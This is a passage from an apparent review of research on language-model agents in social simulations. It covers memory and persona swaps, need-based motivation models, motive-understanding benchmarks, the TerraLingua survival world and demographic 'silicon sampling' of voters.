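Distance from the average also doesn't show direction, so an agent could reach 0.6 by becoming unusual in a way unrelated to authoritarianism. But when the researchers plotted the two dimensions along which agents varied most, the altered copies lay between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one.

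The persona influences what goes into memory, so the result is not a clean comparison of character and experience. Alisch and colleagues give the example of an agent that others ignore. An anxious persona would probably record this, while a purely task-focused one might not. The persona also affects how the agent words the note, so the authoritarian agent's memory is partly a second description of an authoritarian, written by a model playing one. To separate the effect of the persona from that of the events, researchers could have an ordinary agent read the authoritarian agent's conversations and write its own notes. If those notes influenced other agents much less than the originals did, most of the effect would come from the writer's persona rather than the events.

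All 20 exchanges also used the same authoritarian donor and the same model. A donor this extreme may well write unusually forceful notes, and with a milder one the persona could have more influence relative to the notes. Outside researchers can't easily test this because Prior Computers, the company that owns the simulation software, has not released it. The analysis scripts and processed data are available on request.

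### Restarting the society after an exchange

The researchers also tested whether an exchange changes how agents behave around other agents. They restarted the authoritarian agent's run from its final state, this time exchanging two agents' conversation histories as well as their memories, and compared the next 24 hours with a restart in which they changed nothing.

By the end of the original run, the authoritarian agent had fallen silent. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history also took no action on any platform, whereas it took 49 actions in the unchanged restart. Agents write down their reasoning before acting, and in all 45 turns, starting with the next one, the ordinary agent's wording was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own from the unchanged restart. The authoritarian agent took four actions when given the ordinary agent's memory and history, and its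 reasoning resembled the ordinary agent's in all 43 turns.

Much of this may come from the conversation history. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text before it, and a long transcript in which an agent repeatedly decides to do nothing contains a strong pattern. Exchanging only the memories at a restart would show how much they contribute.

The researchers also exchanged the memories and histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who kept their own personas and accounts. Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages, compared with 53 in the unchanged restart, and 37% of them went to Leonard's lasting partners. One of these partners, Mary, had sent Leonard 574 messages in the unchanged restart, but after the exchange she sent him none and sent Jacquelynn 30. Leonard still wrote to Mary because his account still followed hers, but he used private messages, as Jacquelynn had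 done, instead of public posts.

In a further restart, Leonard and Jacquelynn exchanged personas but kept their own memories and histories. The researchers scored each altered agent from 0, for behaving as it had in the unchanged restart, to 1, for behaving like the donor of its new persona or memory and history. For the choice between private messages and public posts, exchanging memory and history gave a score of 0.93, and exchanging personas gave 0.13. For the number of actions, both exchanges gave 0.54. Only two agents received a new persona, so the comparison is tentative.

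### What the persona still does

Every agent in these exchanges still had a persona, even if its memories came from another agent. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens without one. The case began when Paul, a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.5, started referring to Paul as somebody else. A software fault had been dropping the persona from the prompt after the first turn of each session, while keeping the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault and followed it with automated status checks, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for instance by treating a message to Paul as not its concern, compared with none of 20 sessions when every prompt included the persona.

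An agent's history could keep it in character for a while. In 20 sessions where the agent had just had a rich conversation with a person instead of an automated check, it never referred to Paul as somebody else. But agents that seemed to have recovered from the fault usually identified themselves as Claude when asked whom the user was talking to, because without a persona they had returned to the model's default character.

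Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, go further and call personality the dominant influence on agents. They ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and varied the personality file, the model or the operating rules. Average message length ranged from 9 words for one personality to 261 for another, a wider range than between models. However, the 9-word agent's file included an instruction to speak rarely, so it partly prescribed the behaviour they measured. They also never gave an agent another's memories, so their result doesn't contradict that of the exchange.

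### Agents that start out the same

Because personas shape memories, the exchange can't show whether agents would develop differences without personas. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* with ten agents based on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The agents started with no personality or memories and differed only in their names and positions on an empty grid. At each step, an agent sent a message to any others within five squares, wrote a new summary of its situation as its memory, and moved.

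On a Myers-Briggs test at the start, nine of the ten agents scored as INFJ and one as INTJ. After 100 steps, they fell into five types. The most common were ISTJ, described in the test as orderly and practical, and ENTJ, described as outspoken and good at organising. The agents also invented caves, trees and treasure that the grid did not contain, and these spread among agents that were close enough to talk.

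The agents answered the test from a prompt that contained little more than their name, position and latest summary. They had no personas, so the summaries are the most likely cause of the differences in their answers. This supports the idea that memory can make agents answer differently even when no persona has shaped that memory, although a questionnaire doesn't show that they would also behave differently. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) notes that such studies leave the mechanism behind the differences implicit.

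The change in types also exaggerates the change in answers, because the agents started near the midpoint on three of the test's four dimensions, where a few different answers are enough to change the letter. Interaction explains only part of the change. In further trials, ten for each message range, agents that could exchange messages ended up with more types than agents that could not. But ENTJ was the most common final type even when agents could not exchange messages, although almost every agent in the original run had started as INFJ. Having a memory to read, even one written in isolation, seems to have changed how the model answered.

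## Motivation as changing needs: simulated city residents

Need levels give an agent a reason to act when nobody has spoken to it. Ruth's prompt, for example, rated her wish for company at 8 out of 10, a number that the program raised while she was alone. Need levels are older than language-model agents. In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), each need is modelled as a tank that leaks at its own rate, and the agent acts to refill it. The rule-based simulation in *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (2020) also has needs that run down, and is designed to keep agents from attending only to the most urgent one.

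A program can keep track of the numbers and let a language model decide what to do about them. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, built simulated city residents this way and compared their movements with those of people in Beijing. The agents' motivation follows the hierarchy of needs that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943, which runs from bodily needs through safety, love and belonging, and esteem to self-actualisation, the wish to fulfil one's potential. In Maslow's theory, people turn to the higher needs once they have met the lower ones.

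### From a need to an action

Bodily needs such as hunger and fatigue follow a formula:

N(t) = min(N_max, N(t−1) + Inc(t) − ΔN(t−1))

N(t) is the strength of the need at step t, Inc(t) is its natural increase, and ΔN(t−1) is the amount the agent's last action satisfied. If Ruth's hunger is 0.7, rises by 0.05 and falls by 0.5 after a meal, the new level is 0.25. The formula has a maximum but no minimum, so the same meal eaten at a hunger of 0.3 would leave Ruth at −0.15 unless another part of the program prevents it.

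Social needs change through events. The program adds up the effects of active events, which the agent started, and passive events, which happened to it:

N(t) = min(N_max, N(t−1) + sum of effects of active events + sum of effects of passive events)

The language model estimates each effect from the agent's profile, current state and memories of similar events. Suppose Ruth's wish for company is 0.6. If the model judges that phoning a friend lowers it by 0.2 and that an unanswered message to Daniel raises it by 0.1, the new level is 0.5. In an example from the paper, a social rejection increases an agent's wish for company. Some people would rather be left alone after a rejection, so the formula's exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about people. The published prompt also asks the model for new values of hunger and fatigue, but the paper does not explain how these fit with the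 formula for bodily needs.

Once a need is active, the model lists actions that could satisfy it and scores each from 0 to 1 on three factors. These come from the theory of planned behaviour, developed by the psychologist Icek Ajzen. Attitude is how much the agent likes the action, the social norm is how far others would approve, and perceived control is how feasible the action seems. The program chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

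I(a) = w₁ · attitude + w₂ · norm + w₃ · control

The first three columns of scores below come from an example in the paper, and the last is their average, which assumes equal weights.

| Action | Attitude | Social norm | Perceived control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home and cook dinner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Order food delivery | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Visit a nearby restaurant | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

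The paper does not give the weights, which can change the choice. With equal weights, the agent cooks. If perceived control had 70% of the weight and the other two factors 15% each, the agent would order delivery, which would score 0.795 against 0.745 for cooking. The model then breaks the chosen action into steps, such as leaving the office, buying ingredients, going home and cooking.

These equations update each need separately and do not rank hunger above loneliness. The paper also gives no rule for choosing between two strong needs, so it is unclear how Maslow's ordering takes effect.

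### Movements in Beijing, with and without needs

Yan and colleagues compared the agents' movements with those of 159 people in Beijing over seven days. They measured the spread of each person's locations (the radius of gyration), the number of places visited per day, and the number and order of intentions per day. They then reran the simulation without the motivation component. The table gives the errors, along with those of the two conventional mobility models that did best on travel radius.

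| Method | Travel radius | Places per day | Intentions per day | Intention sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with needs | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.094 |
| Agents without needs | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.171 | 0.392 |
| Act2Loc | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.391 |
| DiffTraj | 0.027 | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.597 |

Removing the needs made the error in travel radius 16 times as large. But Act2Loc, a conventional model that generates movement records, came within 0.001 of the full agents on radius and within 0.004 on places per day, so a simulation can reproduce how far people travel without modeling their needs. The agents' clear advantage over Act2Loc is in the sequence of intentions, where their error was about a quarter of Act2Loc's.

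A second paper, *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), attributes the same success to the realistic city map instead. The researchers tested agents with the same two psychological theories and reported the same four scores, to three decimal places. The conventional models' scores are identical too, although this paper counts 169 residents. When the researchers replaced the map with a language model that made up destinations, distances and travel times, the error in radius rose to 0.427.

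Needs and the map may well both be necessary, since an agent that wants dinner but has no map, or has a map but no reason to go anywhere, will move unrealistically. But the two experiments can't show how much each contributes, and the score of 0.023 shouldn't count as a separate success for each. Yan and colleagues don't describe what makes an agent go out once they have removed its needs. If they put nothing in their place, the comparison shows that the design breaks without the motivation component. To show that needs work better than another source of motivation, they would have to replace them with one, such as a fixed timetable.

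### Social trips and a pandemic

Two further tests concern other parts of the agents. In the first, Yan and colleagues removed the step that scores actions, then compared the agents' social trips with two weeks of New York City check-ins from Foursquare, an app for recording visits to places. Both versions had the same level of social need, so the difference between them reflects planning.

| | Social trips, share of all trips | Median distance | Social trips within 5 km |
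|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 15.4% | 5.02 km | 49.9% |
| Agents with planning | 12.3% | 3.44 km | 62.1% |
| Agents without planning | 23.3% | 8.06 km | 25.2% |

Planning brought the agents closer to the data, but they overcorrected, making too few social trips and staying too close to home. This may be because the model rates nearby visits and online contact as highly feasible, while real people sometimes cross a city to see a particular friend.

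The other test covered six weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic and compared the full agents with agents that could not learn from experience. By week 3, movement in the real data had dropped to 0.225 of its reference level, compared with 0.297 for the full agents and 0.630 for those without learning. By week 6, the figures were 0.139, 0.110 and 0.190. The full agents also reproduced a difference between income groups. The figures for high-income and low-income groups were 11.8% and 16.4% among real residents, 9.8% and 12.9% among the full agents, and about 19% for both groups without learning. The paper calls these figures reductions, but they are probably the share of movement that remained, because they match the week 6 levels.

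### Other designs with needs

*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) added five needs to the Smallville design: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each is scored from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully satisfied. Energy starts at 10 and the others at 5. When a level drops to 3 or below, the program describes it in words, from "slightly hungry" at 3 to "extremely hungry" at 0, and asks the model whether to change the day's plan. After each activity, the model judges which needs it satisfied, and the program raises those levels by 1. The other levels each have a set chance of dropping by 1.

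Three volunteers checked these judgements for 144 activities from one simulated day. They agreed with the model almost completely about fullness, but the model judged far too often that activities satisfied other needs. It judged that 47.2% of activities satisfied the need for social contact, while the volunteers put the figure at 24.3%. For health, the figures were 34% and 4.9%. When the pharmacist John Lin handled medicine for customers, the model counted this as good for his own health, and it counted checking the stock as social. An agent whose work keeps satisfying its social need in this way will seldom become lonely. Nobody compared the agents' days with those of real people.

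*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, by Yiding Wang and colleagues (2024), describes D2A, an agent that chooses its daily activities according to its own desires. The researchers report that its behaviour varies and adapts much as people's does. They also conclude that D2A makes simulated activities more rational, but they base this on a comparison with other language-model agents, and more rational activities are not necessarily more human.

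In *MobileCity* (Ye, Bougie and colleagues, 2025), needs decay at different rates for different personas. If C is an agent's level of satisfaction and D its decay rate, then after a time Δt

C(t + Δt) = C(t) − D · Δt, kept between 0 and 1

In MobileCity, residents who live alone lose social connection faster, and poorer residents attach more importance to financial security. These assumptions are plausible, but because they are built into the program, it would produce lonely single people even if they were false. Agents also have habits, which strengthen when they repeat an activity at the same time of day, and obligations, which come from a calendar based on a survey. The researchers compared 4,000 agents with real data on activities and transport. Among unemployed people aged 25 to 44 with medium incomes, for example, walking took up 90.0% of travel time in the simulation and 88.8% in reality.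 This comparison supports the group averages, but only GPT-4o judged whether individual agents' days looked human, giving MobileCity 4.09 out of 5 and Humanoid Agents 3.30.

Yan and colleagues ran their tests on AgentSociety, a platform that simulates a city's transport, social networks and economy. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the platform to simulate more than 10,000 agents and five million interactions. They studied polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane, and report that the outcomes agreed with real-world results. The journal version, published in July 2026, adds urban sustainability. The reported agreement is on collective patterns, so it is weak evidence that the individual agents have the right needs.

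### Where the daily rhythm comes from

Yan and colleagues plotted their agents' needs over the day and found regular peaks, as in the real data. Without the motivation component, the agents' needs fluctuated irregularly. But a need formula can produce regular peaks by itself. Suppose each step lasts half an hour, hunger rises by 0.05 per step, and Ruth eats whenever it reaches 0.7. If a meal takes one step and lowers her hunger to 0.25, it returns to 0.7 nine steps later. She will eat every five hours even if the language model contributes nothing.

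The choice of rates affects when an agent becomes hungry or tired. In Humanoid Agents, fullness drops by an average of 1 point every five hours and energy by 1 point every hour. An agent that got up at six and neither ate nor rested would typically count as tired by one in the afternoon but not as hungry until four. Wang, Chiu and Chiu chose these rates, rather than measuring them in people, so that needs would influence behaviour enough. In MobileCity, employed agents' fullness rises at 8:00, 12:00 and 18:00, but the program also rules out activities that don't suit the time of day, such as breakfast at night, and fixes working hours through the calendar.

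To measure how much the formula contributes, a modeller can keep it and replace the language model with random choices among suitable actions. Any peaks that remain come from the formula. The modeller can also learn the rates from data. *Learning to Simulate Daily Activities via Modeling Dynamic Human Needs* (2023) did this without a language model, by training a system to imitate recorded activities while representing needs that change continuously. A learned curve can still misrepresent people's motives, because the records contain only what they did.

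### Whether the motives are right

If Ruth goes to a café every Friday at six, she may be hungry, lonely or in the habit of going. Her movement record would be the same in each case, and her recorded intention, to eat out, could be too. But her motive affects when she would stay at home: after a late lunch if she goes because she is hungry, or when Daniel visits if she goes because she is lonely. To test the agents' motives, researchers would need to ask people several times a day how hungry, tired or lonely they felt, record what they did next, and check whether agents with the same need levels did the same. None of the comparisons with movement data tests motives this way.

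Psychologists also dispute Maslow's ordering. Steven Reiss, for instance, described 16 basic desires whose strength differs from person to person, with no common order. People skip meals to finish work they care about, and they take risks for friends. The experiments with agents offer little support for the hierarchy either, although Wang, Chiu and Chiu interpret their results as supporting it because the bodily needs had the largest effects. When they started each of eight agents with one need at zero, the time spent satisfying it rose by an average of 156% for health, 56% for energy, 35% for fullness and 12% for social contact, and fell by 9% for fun.

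However, the agents normally spent 2.75 hours a day eating and 8.75 hours in company, so the 35% increase in eating among hungry agents and the 12% increase in time in company among lonely agents both come to about an hour. Individual agents also differed widely from these averages. Rachel Green, a character from the television series *Friends*, spent 45% less time eating when she started the day extremely hungry.

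Another objection is that needs only make an agent react. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, argue that needs such as hunger give an agent no basis for weighing long-term aims like achievement against pleasure. Their household agent has a fixed weight for each of seven values, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, and looks for plans with the highest total gain:

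value gain = sum over steps of (w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇)

ΔV is how much a step advances a value, and w is how much the agent cares about that value. A modeller can make an agent ambitious or easy-going by changing w. But a language model still estimates ΔV during planning, so this design has the same main weakness as the others.

### How well models understand human motives

All these designs rely on the model's understanding of motives, which *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests directly. It contains 200 scenarios about people with detailed profiles, half of them invented and half based on Amazon reviews and blog posts. Each scenario has three multiple-choice questions, in which the model has to infer a person's motive from their behaviour, their behaviour from their motive, and both from the situation alone. Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers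 corrected them by hand. Five people then answered each question, and their answers matched the intended ones 93% of the time.

GPT-4o scored highest of 29 models on MotiveBench, at 80.89%. Reasoning step by step lowered its score to 76.33% and lowered most other models' scores too. Yong and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned towards the most logical motive, while people chose the one that suited the situation. They found the models too rational and too idealistic, and weak on love and belonging. Yan and colleagues' design depends most on the model's judgement for needs of that kind, since it uses a formula for hunger and fatigue. Zhang, Yan and colleagues' agents, which produced the same Beijing scores, ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that scored 68.05% on MotiveBench.

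A newer test, *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. It uses 1,000 picture stories in which later images can change the most likely motive. In one, a woman at a formal dinner reaches for her phone, apparently out of curiosity, but a later image shows her looking at family photographs because she feels alone. A behaviour can have several motives, and an answer is an exact match only if it includes all of them and no others. On questions that described Maslow's needs in terms of the story, people gave exact matches 78.6% of the time, while the best model, Phi-4-multimodal, did so 52.9% of the time.

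The gap may be smaller for current models, because the eight tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and several were small. The three people who took the test were also computer-science graduate students, like the three who set the correct answers, which may have raised the human score. Most of the stronger models erred mainly by naming motives that the annotators did not choose. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash did this nearly three times as often as they missed a correct motive. The model in Humanoid Agents made a similar mistake three years earlier, when it judged that a stock check involved social contact.

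## Motivation as stated goals: the TerraLingua experiment

The simplest way to give an agent a motive is to write it in the prompt. Ruth's prompt said that she wanted to mend the shed roof before it rained. Unlike a need level, a stated goal requires no formula or updating, and it can express aims that have little to do with bodily needs, such as keeping a friend or winning an argument.

### Private goals in a conversation

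*SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced Sotopia, an environment in which pairs of agents have stated goals. Each task includes a scenario, two characters' profiles and a goal for each character that the other can't see. For example, Ruth might want to get her ladder back without losing Daniel's friendship, and Daniel might want to avoid admitting that he broke it. Two language models play the characters through speech, gestures and physical actions. GPT-4 and human raters score the characters on seven dimensions, including believability, keeping secrets, the effect on the relationship and goal completion (*SOTOPIA-π*, 2024). The score for goal completion runs from 0 to 10 (*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, 2025).

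A high score for goal completion means that the character got what it wanted. Real people often don't, because they give up, lose their temper or are too embarrassed to ask, so a simulation in which everyone scores 10 would be unrealistic. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) compared agents with people over a series of encounters and found that agents with a simple memory became worse at achieving their goals, whereas people did consistently well.

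### Selfish and altruistic players

Economic games let researchers measure how a goal affects choices. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo play two games in altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive roles. They wrote three descriptions of each role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" for altruism and a "ruthless equities trader" for competitiveness. In a control group, they described players as participants in a psychology experiment or as helpful assistants, or gave no description. They combined each description with 30 random variations in details such as capital letters and the names of the choices, which made 450 simulated players.

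The first game was a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other got nothing. The partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with either cooperation or defection and then copying the player's previous choice. In the second game, the Dictator Game, the player divided a sum of money and the partner had to accept the split.

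| Role | Cooperative choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share given away in the Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is sensible in both games, but the difference between altruistic and cooperative players in the Dictator Game was not statistically significant. The median player in both groups gave away half, which is fair rather than self-sacrificing. The prompt also told every player, including the altruists, that the object was to earn money for themselves, so the altruists' donations reflect how the model reconciled two contradictory goals.

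In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players in the cooperative role responded strongly to their partner's behavior. With the June 2023 version of the model, their odds of cooperating were more than six times as high when a tit-for-tat partner opened with cooperation as when it opened with defection. But they cooperated about equally with a permanent defector and with a tit-for-tat partner that had opened with defection, although a single cooperative choice would have led the tit-for-tat partner to cooperate again. Phelps and Russell had expected altruists to cooperate whatever their partner did. Only the November 2023 version came close to this, cooperating at least 75% of the time. Its odds of cooperating were still 42% lower against a permanent defector than against a permanent cooperator, but Phelps and Russell did not count this difference as significant because they had set an unusually strict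 threshold.

Players with the same role also varied widely in how likely they were to cooperate. In the researchers' statistical model, a player one standard deviation more cooperative than others in the same role had about 2.7 times their odds of cooperating. The odds differed by a factor of about 4 between the altruistic and competitive averages, so details such as capital letters and the exact wording of the role mattered almost as much as the role itself.

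Phelps and Russell did not run the games with people. They judge that the model players were roughly as generous as people in published studies, but point out that nobody is purely altruistic or purely competitive, so the separate roles have no human equivalent. The descriptions also include occupations, so a model playing an equities trader may defect because it expects traders to be ruthless, regardless of the rest of the description.

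### A world where agents can starve

In these games and conversations, an agent has little to do except pursue its goal. TerraLingua, which researchers at the IT company Cognizant introduced in March 2026, also requires agents to stay alive. It is one of the few simulations in which researchers varied motivation, memory and personality separately.

Twenty agents, all based on a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek, start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each begins with 50 units of energy and loses one per step. Agents regain energy by moving onto food, which is scarce and concentrated in a few places. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent can reproduce alone by using 50 units of energy, and its offspring inherit its trait scores with random changes. It can also give energy to nearby agents, steal energy from them or send them messages.

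Agents can leave texts on the grid, which others can read, change or destroy. Some of these texts outlast their authors by many generations. One began as a note that food was at a certain square, and others became survival guides, rules for sharing energy and declarations of independence. Apart from these texts, an agent knows about the past only from a record of its previous step and a short note to itself that it rewrites at every step.

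Every agent reads the same rules. To vary motivation, the researchers changed only the paragraph that follows them:

- With no motivation, the prompt ends after the rules.
- With minimal motivation, it says that the agent has no set goal and may choose its own. It suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting, and adds that the hidden workings of the world and the effects of the texts await discovery.
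- With creative motivation, it says that the agent is "driven by a desire to create and innovate" and should take risks. It also asks for a balance between survival and creative expression.

In other conditions, the researchers kept the minimal wording and changed something else. The table gives averages over five runs of each condition. A run ended when all the agents were dead, or after 3,000 steps.

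| Condition | Steps survived | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal motivation | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative motivation | 108 | 9.62 |
| Minimal, with a record of 20 past steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Minimal, with a record of 20 past steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Minimal, with texts that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Populations with no motivation and those with minimal motivation survived about equally long. The averages differ by 82 steps, or 408 steps over all five runs, so a single run that happened to last longer could account for the difference.

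The agents with "no motivation" still had reasons to act. Their prompt described them as living beings and explained what would kill them. Their traits included a fertility score between 0.5 and 1, with 1 meaning an extremely high desire to reproduce. Language models may also need little prompting to write and cooperate. In Jones and Hauert's *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three agents with minimal prompts and a shared store of decaying text cooperated spontaneously, worked out ways to manage the store and produced increasingly complex texts.

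Agents given the minimal wording wrote more than twice as many texts as agents given no such wording. They may have written more because they were free to choose a goal, or because they were told that the texts had effects to discover. Testing a version that offered the same freedom without mentioning texts would separate the two explanations.

### Writing instead of eating

The collapse under creative motivation is too large to attribute to chance. The five creative runs lasted 539 steps in total, compared with 8,357 for the five minimal runs. The researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each agent's log and tag its actions. It recorded an average of 4.22 instances of creating a text, 0.25 of sustained foraging and 0.018 of reproduction per agent.

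These counts are not exact, because Claude merged similar events. The program recorded 9.62 texts per agent, more than twice Claude's figure. But the length of the runs fits Claude's account. A population that obtained no food would have run out of energy long before step 108, so some agents must have eaten. The average run ended soon after the first generation would have reached its maximum age of 100, as one would expect if hardly any agents had offspring.

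The researchers conclude that too much motivation destabilises a population and too little suppresses creativity. However, the three prompts differ in their goals as well as in how strongly they urge the agents on. A paragraph about finding food and raising offspring, as forceful as the creative prompt, might have produced the longest-lived population. The creative prompt did explicitly call for a balance with survival, but that clause apparently had too little influence among several sentences about creating, experimenting and taking risks.

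Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes two other ways in which texts reduced eating, each from a separate run. In one run, an agent claimed the territory at the start, and others formed a "peace alliance" against it. For about 70 steps, the population mostly wrote manifestos and counter-manifestos, and ate and reproduced very little. In the other run, agents repeatedly edited a vague warning about unknown dangers into the claim that all food areas were fatal. They even gave one another energy to help spread it, and the population starved although food was plentiful.

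The second population's texts suggest that the agents avoided food because they believed it would kill them, so the goal in the prompt was not the problem. A modeller who saw only their movements might conclude that they had no wish to survive, and rewrite the goal.

Populations lasted longest when agents could write texts but not read them. This fits the idea that reading and editing texts takes agents away from food, though the agents that could not read also had shorter prompts.

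### Twenty remembered steps

When agents had a record of 20 past steps instead of one, populations survived less than half as long and agents wrote about half as many texts. The researchers attribute this to cognitive load, meaning that the model made worse decisions because it had more to process. But the longer record changed both how much agents knew about their past and how long their prompts were.

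Some results don't fit the idea that the agents with the longer record were simply overloaded. They gave energy to others more often than agents with the short record, whereas remembering more encounters made Hishiki and colleagues' agents stop cooperating. They also built further on earlier texts. Another Claude model traced which texts had inspired which, and the longest chain averaged 200 texts with the longer record and 175 with the short one, even though the populations with the longer record had less time to produce it.

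Two further conditions would separate the effect of memory from that of prompt length. In one, the program would condense the 20 steps into a few sentences, so that agents remembered more without reading much more. In the other, it would pad the record of a single step with irrelevant text. If populations collapsed only with the padding, prompt length would be the cause.

Five runs is also a small sample for an outcome that can vary so widely. The runs with the longer record lasted 3,776 steps in total, 4,581 fewer than those with the short one. Two populations surviving to step 3,000 instead of dying early could account for that difference. The same caution applies to the surprising result that populations with more food died out sooner, which comes from comparing the two conditions with the longer record and the same wording. Claude recorded more aggression when food was plentiful, but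 chance may also have contributed to the earlier extinctions.

### Agents without traits

In most conditions, each agent had random scores for the Big Five, honesty and dominance. The researchers added the last two to offset the model's tendency to cooperate. Even so, helpful acts such as sharing energy often outnumbered purely selfish ones, and conflict was rare.

Removing the traits did not change the complexity of the texts, a measure that combines word rarity, repetition, unpredictability of wording and grammatical depth. Agents with and without traits both scored 0.68, while the creative agents scored 0.73. Texts by agents without traits had a larger share of the possible links to earlier texts, but these links were spread more evenly. Fewer texts both drew on many earlier ones and inspired many later ones, as the most influential texts had done when agents had traits.

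The researchers do not list this condition among the long-lived ones, which suggests that populations without traits died out sooner. If so, personality may not be the reason, because fertility was on the same list of traits. If the researchers removed it with the others, the agents also lost an explicit desire to reproduce. Removing every score except fertility would show whether losing the other traits shortens a population's survival.

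When agents did have traits, they sometimes used them to divide up work. In several runs, they wrote guides that assigned exploration to agents high in openness, safety to those high in neuroticism and route planning to those high in conscientiousness. The agents based these roles on what the trait names suggest rather than on who had proved good at each task, although a real community might also send its most curious members exploring.

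Distinct customs can also develop from an agent without trait scores. In July 2026, Cognizant opened a version of TerraLingua in which anyone can add an agent. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes an agent that started with only a name and began writing poems. Its descendants wrote nearly 6,000 more over about 28 generations. This is a single striking case from a world with many agents, but the poems each generation left behind plausibly explain why the next one continued.

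Cognizant also reports that whether agents kept building on one another's work depended more on access to earlier texts and limits on what agents had to process than on the motivational wording. For survival, however, the creative wording made more difference than any other change with published figures.

### The same instructions for people

The three motivation conditions were planned to differ only in wording, so the experiment is good evidence that a paragraph about creativity can make this model neglect food in this world. It is not evidence that people told to be creative would starve, because human hunger becomes harder to ignore the longer it lasts. In TerraLingua, hunger is a falling number in the prompt, and the model can give it as little weight at 5 units as at 50. A program that interrupted agents when their energy ran low, as designs with need levels do, might have kept the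 creative populations alive with the same instructions about creativity.

Researchers could ask people to play on the same grid with the same three paragraphs and pay them for surviving. The players would not be hungry, but their results would show whether people also neglect food when the instructions emphasise creativity. Phelps and Russell suggest something similar for economic games, using prompts to temporarily change how people play. People asked to play a ruthless trader would show how they imagine one, which is a fair comparison for a model playing the same role. Researchers would need to recruit actual ruthless traders to learn how they play.

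## Age, gender and other group labels: accuracy and stereotyping

Modellers seldom know the goals, memories or personality scores of a real population, but a census gives them its ages, genders and incomes. Many simulated people are therefore defined by little else. A demographic persona might describe Ruth only as a 61-year-old woman with a modest income and leave the model to fill in her opinions and habits. For this to work, simulated 61-year-old women would have to hold the same views as real ones, with about as much variety.

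### Voters rebuilt from their profiles

Much of the early optimism about labels came from Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned the answers of thousands of real participants in American political surveys into short first-person profiles, one per person, with sentences such as "Racially, I am white. I am female." They then gave each profile to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for.

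The researchers looked for algorithmic fidelity, their term for the degree to which a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in real groups. They proposed four criteria, without numerical thresholds. People should find the model's answers indistinguishable from human ones and be able to infer the profile from them. The answers should also follow naturally from the profile, and attitudes, demographics and behaviour should be related as they are in human data.

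Their method, silicon sampling, addresses the fact that the people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample:

P(vote) = sum over profiles of P(vote | profile) × P(profile)

A representative survey supplies P(profile), so each kind of person appears in the right proportion. The model supplies P(vote | profile), and the method can't correct errors in those probabilities.

The table shows how often GPT-3 and the matching respondent chose the same presidential candidate.

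| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Women | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Men | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| Over 60 | 85% | 87% | 91% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the results of the 2020 election. But the profiles also included party and ideology, and a woman who is a strong Democrat has a predictable vote even without any information about how women vote. Among independents, whose party affiliation doesn't indicate their vote, agreement was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, although their profiles still included age, gender, race and church attendance. Argyle and colleagues note that independents are hard for anyone to predict. Even so, the figures for women and for people over 60 are weak evidence that GPT-3 captured how gender or age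 affects a vote.

In another test that also used far more than group labels, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between answers when GPT-3 made the predictions differed in strength from those in the human data by an average of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Insiders, outsiders and models

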